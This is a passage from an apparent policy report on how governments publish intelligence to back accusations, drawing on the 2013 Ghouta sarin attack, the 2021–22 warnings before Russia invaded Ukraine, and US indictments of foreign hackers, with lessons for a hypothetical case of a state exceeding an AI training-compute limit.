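All three governments drew on a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which reported that three hospitals it supported had received about 3,600 patients in under three hours and that 355 of them had died. Britain's figure of "at least 350" is close to that number, though Day's committee gave no source for it. France cited MSF, counted 281 bodies in its videos, and allowed for a total of up to 1,500, close to some early rebel estimates. The Trench points out that the Americans gave no indication of how they had reached their figure of 1,429 deaths, including at least 426 children.

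The figures are compatible. Nobody filmed every victim, and some people must have died without reaching one of the three hospitals, so 281 and 355 could both be correct even if 1,429 people died. But a reader who saw only the headline numbers would notice that the American toll was five times the French minimum.

The exactness of the American figure, 1,429, may have made this worse. It suggested that somebody had a list of names, but outsiders had no list to check. The White House had called the figure preliminary, but Obama and his officials later stated "more than 1,400" as fact.

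It's hard to say how much the difference between the figures hurt the governments' credibility. It can't explain Cameron's defeat in the House of Commons, because MPs voted the day before the American figure came out. Zanders thought the larger problem was how little the governments had explained, which let Syria's defenders say nobody had produced firm evidence.

The three documents were also less independent than they looked. All of them relied on the same charity, which protested that governments shouldn't treat its statement as a substitute for the UN investigation or a justification for military action. Day wrote that his committee had worked "in concert with the US intelligence community".

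### What MPs doubted

Cameron's motion blamed the Assad government and said that the response might "require military action". It also promised to wait for the UN inspectors, seek a Security Council resolution and hold another vote before British forces took part. MPs rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). They also voted 332 to 220 against an amendment from the Labour opposition that would have allowed military action on stricter conditions, including "compelling evidence" of the government's responsibility.

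If nobody voted for both texts, 492 MPs supported one that accepted military action in some circumstances, so there was less opposition to force than the headlines suggested. The vote also doesn't show how many MPs believed the intelligence, because anyone who blamed Assad but opposed air strikes had to vote against a motion that combined the two.

Hansard's *House of Commons* (2013) records three MPs raising objections to military action that better intelligence about the attack would not have answered. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary during the invasion of Iraq, said that the Assad regime was probably to blame, but he thought the government had "yet to prove their case" for action and asked what would happen if the first strikes failed. A former member of the same cabinet feared that attacking without UN approval would give Russia and China a precedent. Another MP asked Cameron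 for evidence that outside force would stop the use of chemical weapons.

Others did want more evidence. When an MP asked Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, whether the committee's evidence was compelling, he called it "important" and said more was needed. Vaz (2013), a Labour MP who opposed the motion, wanted a report from the inspectors and an international mandate. Malcolm Rifkind, a Conservative former foreign secretary, answered the demand for compelling evidence by saying that courts convict murderers even when no witness saw them pull the trigger.

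Iraq made both kinds of doubt worse. Speakers in the debate mentioned Iraq 100 times, according to the Remote Warfare Programme's *Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (2018). Straw reminded the House that the evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons had also seemed very strong. Cameron tried to avoid the comparison by saying that no secret report had convinced him and that everyone could watch the videos. Another MP suggested letting Parliament's intelligence committee, whose members had top-secret clearance, read the secret material, but Cameron said only that he would consider it. If he had arranged this before the debate, the committee's members could have told their colleagues whether it supported the letter.

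*Interpreting the Syria vote* (Strong, 2015) says that Cameron had to win both the argument and the vote, which weren't directly linked. Strong's later comparison, *UK intervention in Syria*, adds that Cameron "did not help his case" by publishing an intelligence dossier and a legal summary, presumably because they reminded MPs of 2003. In April 2018, Theresa May ordered an almost identical operation without asking Parliament first, and won majority support afterwards. Her supporters included 56 Conservative and Northern Irish unionist MPs who had opposed Cameron or abstained. Many MPs had come to think that the 2013 result was a mistake, which suggests that their views on using force had changed. But May was also defending a completed operation that responded to a different attack, so the comparison doesn't show what better evidence would have done in 2013.

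### Congress, Russia and the stockpile

On 31 August, Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorize strikes. A Senate committee approved a resolution by 10 votes to 7, but neither chamber held a final vote. Members of Congress could read a longer, classified summary of the evidence. Many opponents of the strikes accepted that Assad's forces had used sarin but objected to joining another war. Alan Grayson, a Democratic congressman, complained that members couldn't see the intelligence reports behind the classified summary.

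The Joint Intelligence Committee reported that Russia had said it had a "good degree of confidence" that the rebels staged the attack to provoke foreign intervention. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the Western evidence unconvincing and treated the appeal to secrecy as a sign that the West had no facts. President Putin repeated the accusation against the rebels in an American newspaper.

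Russia nevertheless helped to arrange the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons. On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry said Assad could avoid an attack by giving up his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea. Five days later, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, and Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. The threat of force probably mattered more than the published evidence. The agreement also didn't require Russia or Syria to admit who had carried out the attack, so State B might accept inspectors more readily if State A didn't insist on a confession.

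But Syria hadn't given up everything. International investigators concluded that its government used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Sheikhoun.

### What the UN inspectors found

The inspectors had come to Damascus to investigate earlier allegations and reached Ghouta five days after the attack. Their samples provided "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had hit three areas, as UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013) reported on 16 September. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council that the results were "overwhelming and indisputable", according to RFE/RL.

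This confirmed two points in the American paper, the nerve agent and the rockets. When that paper came out, Zanders called it credible in The Trench's *US assessment of chemical weapons attack near Damascus* because it gave details that other evidence could disprove.

The inspectors' mandate didn't allow them to say who had fired the rockets. They had only a few hours at each site, and they warned that people might have moved some of the evidence before they arrived. But their report included measurements that others could use, giving likely flight paths for rockets at two of the sites, as the extracts in Informed Comment (2013) show.

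### The dispute over the rockets' range

Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* had already blamed government forces, based on rocket remains, witness accounts and the victims' symptoms. When the UN report came out, the group extended the report's two rocket flight paths on a map. They crossed at a Republican Guard base more than 9 km from both sites, which looked like strong evidence against the government.

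In January 2014, Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, calculated that the type of rocket that hit eastern Ghouta could fly only about 2 km because its wide, blunt warhead created a lot of drag. At that range, it couldn't have come from the base or from the centre of the government-held area on the White House map. Åke Sellström, who led the UN inspection, had already called 2 km a fair guess.

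The calculation undermined one account of where the rockets came from, but it didn't show who fired them. Eliot Higgins, who studies weapons through online videos, replied that government troops held ground within about 2 km of the impact sites and had fired the same type of rocket carrying ordinary explosives. A different type of rocket, with a range of nearly 10 km, had also hit the western suburb of Moadamiyah, so the calculation didn't apply there.

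Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, pointed to hexamine, which the inspectors had found in their samples and which Syria later declared as part of its weapons programme. Critics answered that some ordinary explosives also contain it.

The White House had written only that the rockets came from "regime controlled territory", which is compatible with a range of 2 km. Kerry had gone further and said that the United States knew where the rockets were launched from. The satellite data behind his claim might have settled the dispute, but the government kept it secret.

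Later investigations strengthened the case against Assad's forces. In February 2014, a UN human rights commission found that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile, though the evidence didn't meet its standard for naming them. In 2018, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that laboratories had matched samples from Ghouta to chemicals Syria had handed over. In 2023, French judges issued a warrant for Assad's arrest over the attack. A higher court annulled it because he was still president when they issued it, and judges issued a new one in 2025.

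### Choices for State A

State A has to decide whether to publish one document with its allies or let each ally publish its own. Several documents carry more weight if each ally has its own evidence. But suppose State A announces that the training run has used 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while Ally C cautiously says "at least 3.3 × 10^26". Both statements could be true, but Ally C's figure is below the agreed limit of 5 × 10^26, and State B would quote it as proof of innocence. A low estimate did less damage in the Syrian case because even France's minimum of 281 deaths was a massacre. State A and its allies could agree on the measurements in a joint annex and then write separate judgments, noting which judgments rely on shared intelligence.

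The annex should contain as much raw evidence as State A can safely release. Zanders listed details about samples that he thought governments could publish without exposing anyone, such as the number tested, where each came from and what the laboratories couldn't determine. State A could similarly list the dates of its heat images. It should also avoid drawing an arrow to a specific building on a map or diagram without evidence for that building, because critics can disprove that detail and cast doubt on everything else.

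An exact figure is useful if State A also publishes how it calculated the figure. Otherwise, State A should give a range and say what would raise or lower the total, and its ministers should use that range in their speeches.

Waiting for inspectors might have helped Cameron, because several MPs asked for it. But the UN report came out 18 days after the vote and did not assign responsibility for the attack, so it would have met one of Miliband's conditions but not the demand for compelling evidence against Assad. It also wouldn't have answered Straw's concern about the purpose of the strikes. State A can publish a provisional assessment before any inspection, as the Americans did, and state which findings would prove it wrong. For example, if inspectors found a dozen separate jobs in the site's logs instead of one, State A would have to withdraw its main accusation.

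## Warning in public before Russia invaded Ukraine

The Syrian assessments described an attack that had already happened, but in the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain published intelligence about an invasion that Russia hadn't yet begun and the excuses they expected it to invent. Publishing the expected excuses was prebunking, which means exposing an expected false claim or hostile act before it happens so that it persuades fewer people.

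Jones reconstructs the campaign in a peer-reviewed study for the US Army War College. He relies heavily on interviews that President Biden's officials gave to reporters, and those officials had reason to describe the campaign as a success.

### The private briefings

In mid-October 2021, Biden's advisers told him in the Oval Office that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine on several fronts. Their evidence, from intercepts, informants and satellite pictures, included stocks of food and ammunition as well as troops. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, expected the attack in winter, when frozen ground would suit tanks. Some officials still thought Russia was bluffing. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine that April, and the White House believed a summit in June had ended the crisis.

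Biden shared some of the intelligence with the French, German, Italian and British leaders at the G20 summit in Rome on 30–31 October. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. CIA Director William Burns then went to Moscow and told President Putin by telephone what the Americans had seen and the consequences he would face if he attacked, but the warning had no visible effect.

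In mid-November, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's 30 ambassadors using intelligence that her agencies had downgraded for the meeting. The ambassadors of Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with her. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and said it had too few troops there to occupy Ukraine. Others suspected an exercise or a bluff, or feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack. The doubters asked for more proof and got some, but the Americans held back much of the raw intelligence for fear of leaks.

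*Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) suggests that France and Germany also had less access to Russian secrets, so they couldn't easily check the claim themselves. Their doubts weren't unreasonable, because the Americans knew much more about Russia's plan than about whether Putin would carry it out. Burns had left Moscow in November believing that Putin had decided to invade, but The Intercept (2022) reported that the CIA still judged in classified reports through January that he had not.

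### Agreeing to plan without agreeing on the forecast

After about a month of briefings, the Americans and the doubters agreed that each side could keep its own view of the intelligence, but everyone would start planning in case the Americans were right.

A simple example shows why both sides could accept this. Suppose an ally loses 1 unit by drafting sanctions, but loses 10 if Russia invades and it has none ready. Drafting is worthwhile if the chance of an invasion is above 10%, so an ally that puts the chance at 20% should join one that puts it at 90%. If imposing the sanctions immediately meant losing 8 to avoid the same loss of 10, it would be worthwhile only above 80%, and the two allies would disagree.

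State A could use the same approach. The foreign minister who puts the chance of a breach at 43% won't ban chip exports yet, but she might help write the ban and agree on what evidence would bring it into force.

### What the governments published

Jones reports that the allies' doubts and Burns's failure in Moscow pushed the White House towards going public. Biden's officials also remembered Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when soldiers without insignia let Russia deny its role, and they wanted to speak first this time.

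| Date | Claim | What outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Russia plans an offensive with up to 175,000 troops | The build-up, but not the plan | The build-up continued |
| 14 January | Russian operatives are ready to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine | Very little | Russia blamed Ukraine for staged incidents in February |
| 20 and 22 January | Russia is preparing a new leadership for Ukraine | The records of people the governments named | Russia failed to take Kyiv |
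| 28 January | Russia is building field hospitals and moving blood supplies | The buildings, but hardly the blood | Russia invaded 27 days later |
| 3 February | Russia plans a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity | Nothing | No video matching the full description is known to have appeared |
| 16 February | Russia is adding troops while claiming to withdraw them | Troop movements | Russia invaded eight days later |

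The December release was an authorized leak to The Washington Post of an unclassified document, which contained real satellite pictures that the government had chosen. *Operation Overshare* (*Harper's*, 2022) notes that the Americans counted only 70,000 troops near Ukraine at the time, so the figure of 175,000 was a forecast. It also complains that officials handed reporters this document "on a platter", while reporters can spend years getting old military documents out of the archives.

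In January, the United States and Britain each made a claim about a new leadership in Ukraine. The United States accused four current and former Ukrainian officials, two of them members of parliament, of working for Russia. According to RUSI, Liz Truss, Britain's foreign secretary, announced two days later that Russia was planning to install a pro-Moscow leadership in Kyiv.

On 3 February, State Department spokesman Ned Price said the planned video would show corpses and actors playing mourners. He said Russia had also prepared Ukrainian equipment and Turkish-made drones as props. He produced no picture or transcript. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the evidence, Price replied that he had just given him declassified information. Lee said that a spokesman's statement wasn't evidence, and brought up Iraq. Britain said its own analysis supported the claim, but the public couldn't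 tell whether Britain had a separate source.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to the UN Security Council on 17 February. He acknowledged that some people doubted the Americans because earlier intelligence "ultimately did not bear out". He described the steps he expected Russia to take, from an invented pretext to an attack on Kyiv, and said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia proved him wrong by not invading. But if Russia had not invaded, it would have been unclear whether the warning was false or had worked.

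Giving dates caused more trouble. On 10 February, the agencies told the White House to expect the attack around 16 or 17 February, and the press soon learned the date. When no attack came, officials gave vaguer ranges and then stopped naming dates. Jones notes the concern that they were raising false alarms. As with the 2024 warning about Moscow, doubters could cite the missed date as a reason to dismiss the warnings.

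### Choosing and clearing each item

The process started when a team of policymakers from several departments sent the intelligence agencies the classified items it hoped to use to spoil Russian plans or propaganda. Experts at the agencies decided which items the government could share or publish, and removed anything about how the agencies had obtained them. The agencies were reluctant to publish some of their most sensitive information, but Biden had ordered the effort himself.

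Brett Holmgren, who led the State Department's intelligence bureau, described eight principles for such releases in a 2023 speech, so the government may have written them down only after the invasion. According to Jones, a release should:

- support a defined policy objective;
- fit with other measures, such as sanctions;
- give priority to work with allies and partners;
- add something that open sources don't contain;
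- be convincing and trustworthy;
- justify the risk to sources and methods;
- be easy for its audience to understand;
- go through the agencies' normal coordination.

The fifth principle often conflicts with the sixth, as Price's briefing showed. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire 2022) distinguishes raw intelligence, such as a recorded call, from a finished assessment and from a mere statement of findings. Apart from satellite pictures and confidential briefings to trusted journalists, most releases before the invasion were heavily sanitized statements. These protected sources well but gave reporters like Lee no evidence to examine.

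Clearance could be very quick. On the evening of 22 February, senior officials learned that Russia was about to attack and that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still in the State Department building. Holmgren wrote a version of the intelligence for him and had it approved within 15 minutes. American tearline rules allow 24 hours even for an imminent threat, so State A should keep the people who can approve its wording available at short notice.

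### What commercial pictures could confirm

Anyone could buy satellite pictures of the Russian camps. Open-source researchers also followed units through soldiers' posts on Telegram and even their dating profiles, according to Huminski. These researchers showed how they reached their conclusions, which the intelligence agencies couldn't do. Each time the researchers confirmed a troop movement, the public had more reason to trust the American claims it couldn't check.

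That trust could extend to claims that didn't warrant it. A government that is right about where tanks are parked may still be wrong about a fake video, because the two claims can come from unrelated sources. The pictures also couldn't show what Putin intended. The supporting equipment was better evidence of his intentions. Dylan and Maguire ask why Russia would have sent field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition on such a scale for a bluff.

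### Deterrence

The warnings failed to deter Russia, which invaded on 24 February. Jones thinks it is unfair to blame the disclosures for this. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, while Putin expected a quick victory and believed that Russia could withstand sanctions. Huminski doubts that anything short of Ukraine's surrender would have stopped Putin.

Jones does credit the disclosures with delaying the invasion by spreading doubt and distrust among Russian officials. The evidence for this is weaker. Blinken believed it, but he was defending his own policy. Intercepts reportedly showed Russian officers worrying that the Americans had exposed their plans, but their worry doesn't prove that the invasion was delayed. American officials had said that Putin probably wouldn't attack during the Beijing Winter Olympics, which ended on 20 February. That would explain the timing even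 if the disclosures had no effect.

### Allied unity

The allies stayed together and responded quickly, which Huminski counts as the campaign's clearest success, but the invasion itself explains much of this. Once Russian columns were advancing on Kyiv, France and Germany no longer needed American intelligence to identify the aggressor. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, found that French defence intelligence had believed until the last moment that Russia was bluffing.

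The warnings better explain the speed of the response, because the allies had used the time to prepare. American officials had spent months planning how to respond to different kinds of attack, including how to handle refugees and a cut-off of Russian gas. On 2 February, Biden approved sending about 2,000 troops to Germany and Poland, and the Pentagon moved another 1,000 from Germany to Romania. The response to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 was slower, but that operation was much smaller, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to the warnings alone.

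### Pretexts

Russia still tried to create excuses for the war. In its last days of preparation, it blamed Ukraine for incidents including a car bombing in the east, and accused Ukraine of planning some kind of radioactive event. So the warnings may have stopped some staged incidents, but they didn't stop all of them.

Officials could claim the missing video as a success, but it is poor evidence of one, and it should have slightly lowered a careful listener's trust in them. Suppose a listener thought there was a 60% chance that the plan was real, and a 70% chance that exposure would make Russia drop a real plan. If the plan wasn't real, no video would appear. The absence of a video then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers the listener's belief that the plan was real to about 51%.

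Just before the invasion, separatists showed a burnt car and bodies that they said were victims of a Ukrainian bomb. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, later reported that one skull had cuts like those made in an autopsy, which suggested that someone had placed a corpse at the scene. The incident made Price's claim about staged corpses easier to believe, although it wasn't the elaborate film he had described.

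Even then, it is hard to say how many minds the prebunking changed. Huminski points out that the warnings could have prevented a provocation only if Russia needed one and was staging it mainly for the West. If Russia meant the stories for its own people, Western disbelief mattered little. He thinks the campaign had less effect in China, India and much of the global South, and that critics there could dismiss Bellingcat as a Western mouthpiece. In Europe, the invasion itself discredited Russia's excuses, since a car bomb could not justify attacking the whole country.

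### Ukraine's doubts

Blinken warned President Volodymyr Zelensky privately on 2 November. Zelensky found the information too vague, and when Kuleba asked American officials for details that month, he got none. Zelensky also wondered why the Americans hadn't sent more powerful weapons earlier if the danger was so urgent. He feared that public warnings would damage Ukraine's economy, and that mobilizing the army would let Putin claim that Ukraine was looking for a fight. His advisers worried that the American predictions might start a war.

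Ukraine's own experts were less doubtful. On 20 November its military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly that Russia would attack in January or February, and that the Americans' assessment of the timing was almost the same as his. But Gustafson and colleagues found that Zelensky's administration, like French defence intelligence, thought until the last moment that Russia was bluffing. A president may hesitate to act on a forecast his own analysts accept, because he also has to consider the risk of a bank run.

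Burns was more specific when he visited Kyiv on 12 January. He told Zelensky that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, near the capital, and fly in troops. The name of the airport was of no use to the general public, but Jones says American intelligence helped Ukraine repel the assault there in the first hours of the war.

### The wrong forecast of a quick victory

American analysts expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. They badly misjudged both armies, and their agencies later reviewed the mistake. The French and German officials who said in November that Russia had too few troops to occupy Ukraine were closer to the truth, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew this too.

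The Americans had good access to Russia's plans, but a plan doesn't show whether an army can carry it out. State A could likewise misjudge a model's abilities if it relied on a stolen project plan.

The error did little public damage because the main warning had come true. But it could have affected policy, since governments that expected Kyiv to fall in days had less reason to send weapons for a long war.

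### What American officials told China

The Americans also tried to persuade China, which was friendly with Russia. The day after the invasion, The New York Times reported that American officials had met senior Chinese officials about half a dozen times over three months. They presented intelligence on the build-up and asked China to urge Russia not to invade. The Chinese officials said they didn't think an invasion was coming. After one exchange in December, the Americans obtained intelligence that China had passed the information to Moscow, told the Russians that the United States was trying to sow discord, and said it wouldn't get in the way of Russia's plans.

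The report relied on anonymous American officials, and outsiders couldn't check it. By describing what China had told Russia, the officials also revealed that they had a source on that conversation.

The material may have helped Russia little, since much of the build-up was already visible and Burns had warned Putin directly. Even a small chance that China would intervene could also have made the attempt worthwhile. But State A should assume that State B will read anything it shows to State B's friends. Only the public version of its report, not the version for close allies, would be safe to use in such a meeting.

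### The cost to sources and the chance of a repeat

The releases before the invasion were specific enough to reveal that the Americans had access to Russian planning. Russia's security services had to look for the leaks. Jones counts this partly as a benefit because it took up their time and spread suspicion, but the same search could have uncovered a real informant or a compromised network. Huminski thinks Russia has almost certainly carried out such a search. Outsiders don't know what it found, so they can't judge whether the releases were worth the risk.

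Jones expects the pace and extent of these disclosures to remain unusual, mainly because of that danger. He quotes Burns, who wanted the practice to be "the exception, not the rule". Holmgren was more enthusiastic and called the use of intelligence in diplomacy "a new model for a new era" in the title of his speech.

Dylan and Maguire call the public warnings an evolution, not a revolution. Britain and the United States had been accusing Russia of secret operations more openly since 2017, when American agencies published their findings on its interference in the 2016 election. Both had also created organizations between 2016 and 2018 that, by 2022, were accustomed to making such accusations, especially about hacking. The 2022 disclosures stood out because they were frequent, specific, and made before the invasion.

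Jones and Holmgren may both be partly right. The United States used private warnings again in 2022 and 2023, when it told NATO allies that China was considering supplying Russia with weapons, but this effort was much smaller than the one before the invasion. Public demand can also keep a temporary practice going. Huminski describes how Britain's defence ministry started posting intelligence updates on Twitter as a short-term measure, found that journalists and ministers wanted more, and had to add staff.

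### What carries over to a training run

Outsiders could confirm less of State A's case about State B's data centre for themselves than researchers could confirm of the American case about Russia in 2022. Photographs of Russian camps could show the military build-up growing. State A could photograph the data centre just as easily, but the pictures wouldn't show what its chips were doing.

State A would also have less time. The public campaign lasted 83 days, from 3 December to 24 February, while the example site would pass the limit in 68 days at 40% utilization.

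The invasion proved the main warnings right within weeks. A warning about AI may take longer to confirm, because a training run can pass the limit without anyone outside the building noticing, and a model's dangers may not appear for years. State A should therefore add a prediction that outsiders can check soon, such as the week in which a second cooling plant will start up, provided this doesn't expose the engineer.

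If State B stops the run because of the warning, the prediction may fail and State A may look foolish. State A could guard against this by giving a few allies a dated, more detailed account in advance, including what it expects State B to do if the warning works. Those allies could then tell other governments whether events had matched the account.

Prebunking could work better here than it did against the fake video. If State A expects State B to claim that the site is a weather-forecasting centre, State A can suggest a test in advance. A real centre would have forecasts, produced on a regular schedule and in quantities that fit a 300-megawatt site. A sceptical government could ask State B for them without having to trust State A.

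## Using criminal charges to release intelligence

When reporters asked Ned Price for evidence of the fake video in 2022, he had none to give. American prosecutors have published much more in indictments (formal accusations of a crime), including foreign intelligence officers' names, their units and what they typed at particular times. Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment*, counted more than a dozen indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in hacking, ten of them from 2018.

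American law requires an indictment to give only a short statement of the essential facts, so prosecutors choose to include the extra detail in indictments of foreign hackers. Nextgov's *Why pay attention to indictments of foreign hackers?* (2020) described this detail as part of a strategy to "name and shame" hackers who work for foreign states.

### From a secret lead to a public charge

Suppose State A follows American practice, and its signals agency learns from an intercepted call that a dealer is using false papers to buy chips for State B's site.

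1. The agency gives the police a lead. It usually leaves out how it knows, and the police can't use the lead in court without permission.
2. Prosecutors look for evidence they can show a court. They obtain emails and bank records with court orders, question witnesses and ask companies for their logs. These records can serve as the second genuine source that hides the intercept, although critics of parallel construction would object if prosecutors never told the judge about the call.
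3. The intelligence agencies read the draft and clear each item. If an ally supplied some of the intelligence, it has to consent too.
4. A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens hears the prosecution's evidence in secret. If at least 12 of them find probable cause to believe that the dealer committed the crime, they approve the indictment.
5. The court keeps the indictment sealed until prosecutors ask to publish it. They may wait for an arrest, or for a day that suits the diplomats.

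This can take years, and the run at the example site would be over by then. A criminal complaint is quicker because it needs only an investigator's sworn statement and a judge's approval, but prosecutors still have to find evidence they can use.

### What a grand jury's approval is worth

An indictment gives a foreign minister more to check than a spokesman's statement does. In 2018, American prosecutors named Russian military unit 26165, which reporters at The Insider had already connected to the hacking of Emmanuel Macron's emails, according to Meduza's *Three days before Trump sits down with Putin* (2018). Officials involved in an indictment also answer to a court, and an investigator who lies to a grand jury commits a crime. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) considered such charges often effective for assigning blame because prosecutors have to present facts and reasoning that meet a legal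 standard.

But an indictment requires only probable cause, which is much weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt and may fall short of the 80% confidence that the minister needs before she punishes State B. Grand jurors hear only the prosecution, which doesn't have to show them evidence in the accused's favour. In 2010, federal grand juries refused to indict in only 11 of about 162,000 cases. Prosecutors drop many weak cases before that stage, so the figure doesn't prove that jurors approve everything. Still, their approval gives the minister little reason to trust the charges more than she already trusts the prosecutors.

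Prosecutors have more reason to be careful when they expect to prove their case at trial. They rarely expect a trial when they charge foreign intelligence officers, because the accused stay in their own countries, whose governments won't extradite them.

### The Chinese officers charged in 2014

In May 2014, the Justice Department announced its first indictment of foreign military hackers (Machtiger, 2022, *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*). The indictment accused five Chinese officers of breaking into five American companies and a trade union. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building nuclear power plants in China. Mandiant, a security company, had published a long report on the same military unit the year before, so prosecutors revealed less than they seemed to. China called the charges fabricated and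 suspended a joint working group on hacking, and none of the five officers has stood trial.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The understanding did not cover ordinary spying.

Experts disagree about whether the indictment reduced theft. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that Chinese groups had been breaking into fewer networks since mid-2014. That timing fits the indictment better than the understanding, which came more than a year later. But Xi was also reorganizing the army and fighting corruption in it, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. The United States had also threatened sanctions shortly before the two presidents met, so it's hard to credit the indictment alone for the understanding.

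The decline doesn't seem to have lasted, whatever caused it. In November 2018, a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond what the two presidents agreed, and the next month prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign that had continued into 2018. China denied this too. A few years later, security experts told TechTarget that indictments of state hackers had not reduced attacks.

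### The Russian officers charged in July 2018

On 13 July 2018, three days before President Trump met President Putin in Helsinki, a grand jury charged twelve GRU officers with hacking the Democratic Party and others during the 2016 election. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018) gives the officers' names, units and roles. It also alleges that someone using a GRU-managed server in Moscow searched for a few odd English phrases, including "some hundred sheets", between 4:19 and 4:56 one afternoon. About two hours later, a supposedly independent Romanian hacker used the same phrases in his first blog post.

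Russian investigators could have concluded that the Americans learned of the searches from inside the server, or from an American search company that might have kept a record and handed it over under a court order. The hackers had paid in bitcoin for computers in the United States, according to Dark Reading's *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers*, and police could have traced those purchases without spying. Company records don't as easily explain how prosecutors knew which lieutenant colonel supervised the men who wrote the malicious software. That detail suggests a human source, an intercept or access to the GRU's own network, and it probably gave Russia the most useful clue.

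The indictment didn't persuade everyone, even in Washington. In Helsinki, Trump said he saw no reason why Russia would have been responsible, then said a day later that he had misspoken. Putin offered to let American investigators attend Russian questioning of the twelve in exchange for similar help questioning Americans. In 2020, German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for one of the twelve over an attack on Germany's parliament. They could examine the parliament's computers, so they didn't have to rely on the American indictment.

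### Three governments and the operation in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers next to the headquarters of the OPCW, which had just confirmed Britain's identification of the Skripal poison. Their hire car contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The men had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch sent them home but kept the equipment.

The Dutch government said nothing about it in public until 4 October, when it released photographs of the car boot and the passports and showed a receipt for a taxi ride from a GRU building to a Moscow airport. On the same day, Britain, which had helped the Dutch, blamed the GRU for a series of other cyberattacks. The United States charged seven GRU officers, including the four from The Hague and three of the twelve it had charged in July. Much of the American case concerned the hacking of anti-doping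 agencies, and a Canadian police official took part in the announcement, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers*.

Outsiders could use the Dutch material to investigate further. Bellingcat looked up one of the four men in a leaked Russian car register and found his car listed at the address of his GRU unit, along with the cars of about 305 other people. Russia presumably learned little from the photographs, since it already knew that the Dutch had caught its men and kept their equipment. In 2020, the European Union included all four in its first sanctions for cyberattacks.

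State A and its allies could divide the work in the same way. An ally that seized a shipment of chips could show the crates while State A published the charges, and each government would vouch for evidence it collected itself.

### When the accused came to court

In February 2018, American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over a campaign to influence voters through fake social media accounts. The main funding allegedly came from two Concord companies owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman known as "Putin's chef", according to KPBS's *Citing Security, Feds Drop Case Against Russians* (2020). Prigozhin would have risked prison by coming to the United States, but a company can't be imprisoned. That May, American lawyers for one of the Concord companies, Concord Management and Consulting, appeared in court and pleaded not guilty on its behalf.

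They then asked for the government's evidence, as any defendant can. In January 2019, prosecutors told the court that somebody had posted altered copies of some of that evidence online to discredit the investigation. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Concord was using the case to learn how the United States fights election interference.

Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides before trial which secrets the defence needs, and may let the government provide a summary instead of the original. If the judge finds a summary unfair and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge.

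On 16 March 2020, a few weeks before the trial, prosecutors asked the judge to drop the case against both Concord companies. *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (Jurecic, 2020) quotes their argument that Concord had "no exposure to meaningful punishment". They also said that a trial could expose investigators' tools and techniques, and that the evidence available to them had changed since the indictment. The judge agreed within hours, and her order prevents the government from bringing the charge again, according to emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War against DOJ*. The 13 people and the third company remained under indictment.

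The dismissal didn't show that the accusation was false. Prigozhin boasted in 2022 that he had interfered in American elections. But emptywheel's *How the Concord Management Prosecution Fell Apart* describes how, at the time of the dismissal, Trump and others falsely claimed that the whole prosecution had collapsed to cast doubt on Russian interference in general.

State A can also protect the engineer by dropping a case, but State B would call that an admission of weakness. To avoid this, State A should charge only people who will stay in State B, though an accusation never tested in court will persuade fewer sceptics. Before charging a company that can hire lawyers, State A should be sure it can win using only evidence it is willing to show.

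### The case of the Google engineer

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer accused of stealing files about AI data centres, did stand trial. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

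Seven months later, the judge dismissed the espionage counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit when he took the files in 2022 and early 2023. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

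The trial therefore tested the claim that mattered most to other governments, that China was involved, and the prosecution failed to prove it. The American government could still act on a lower standard of proof, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

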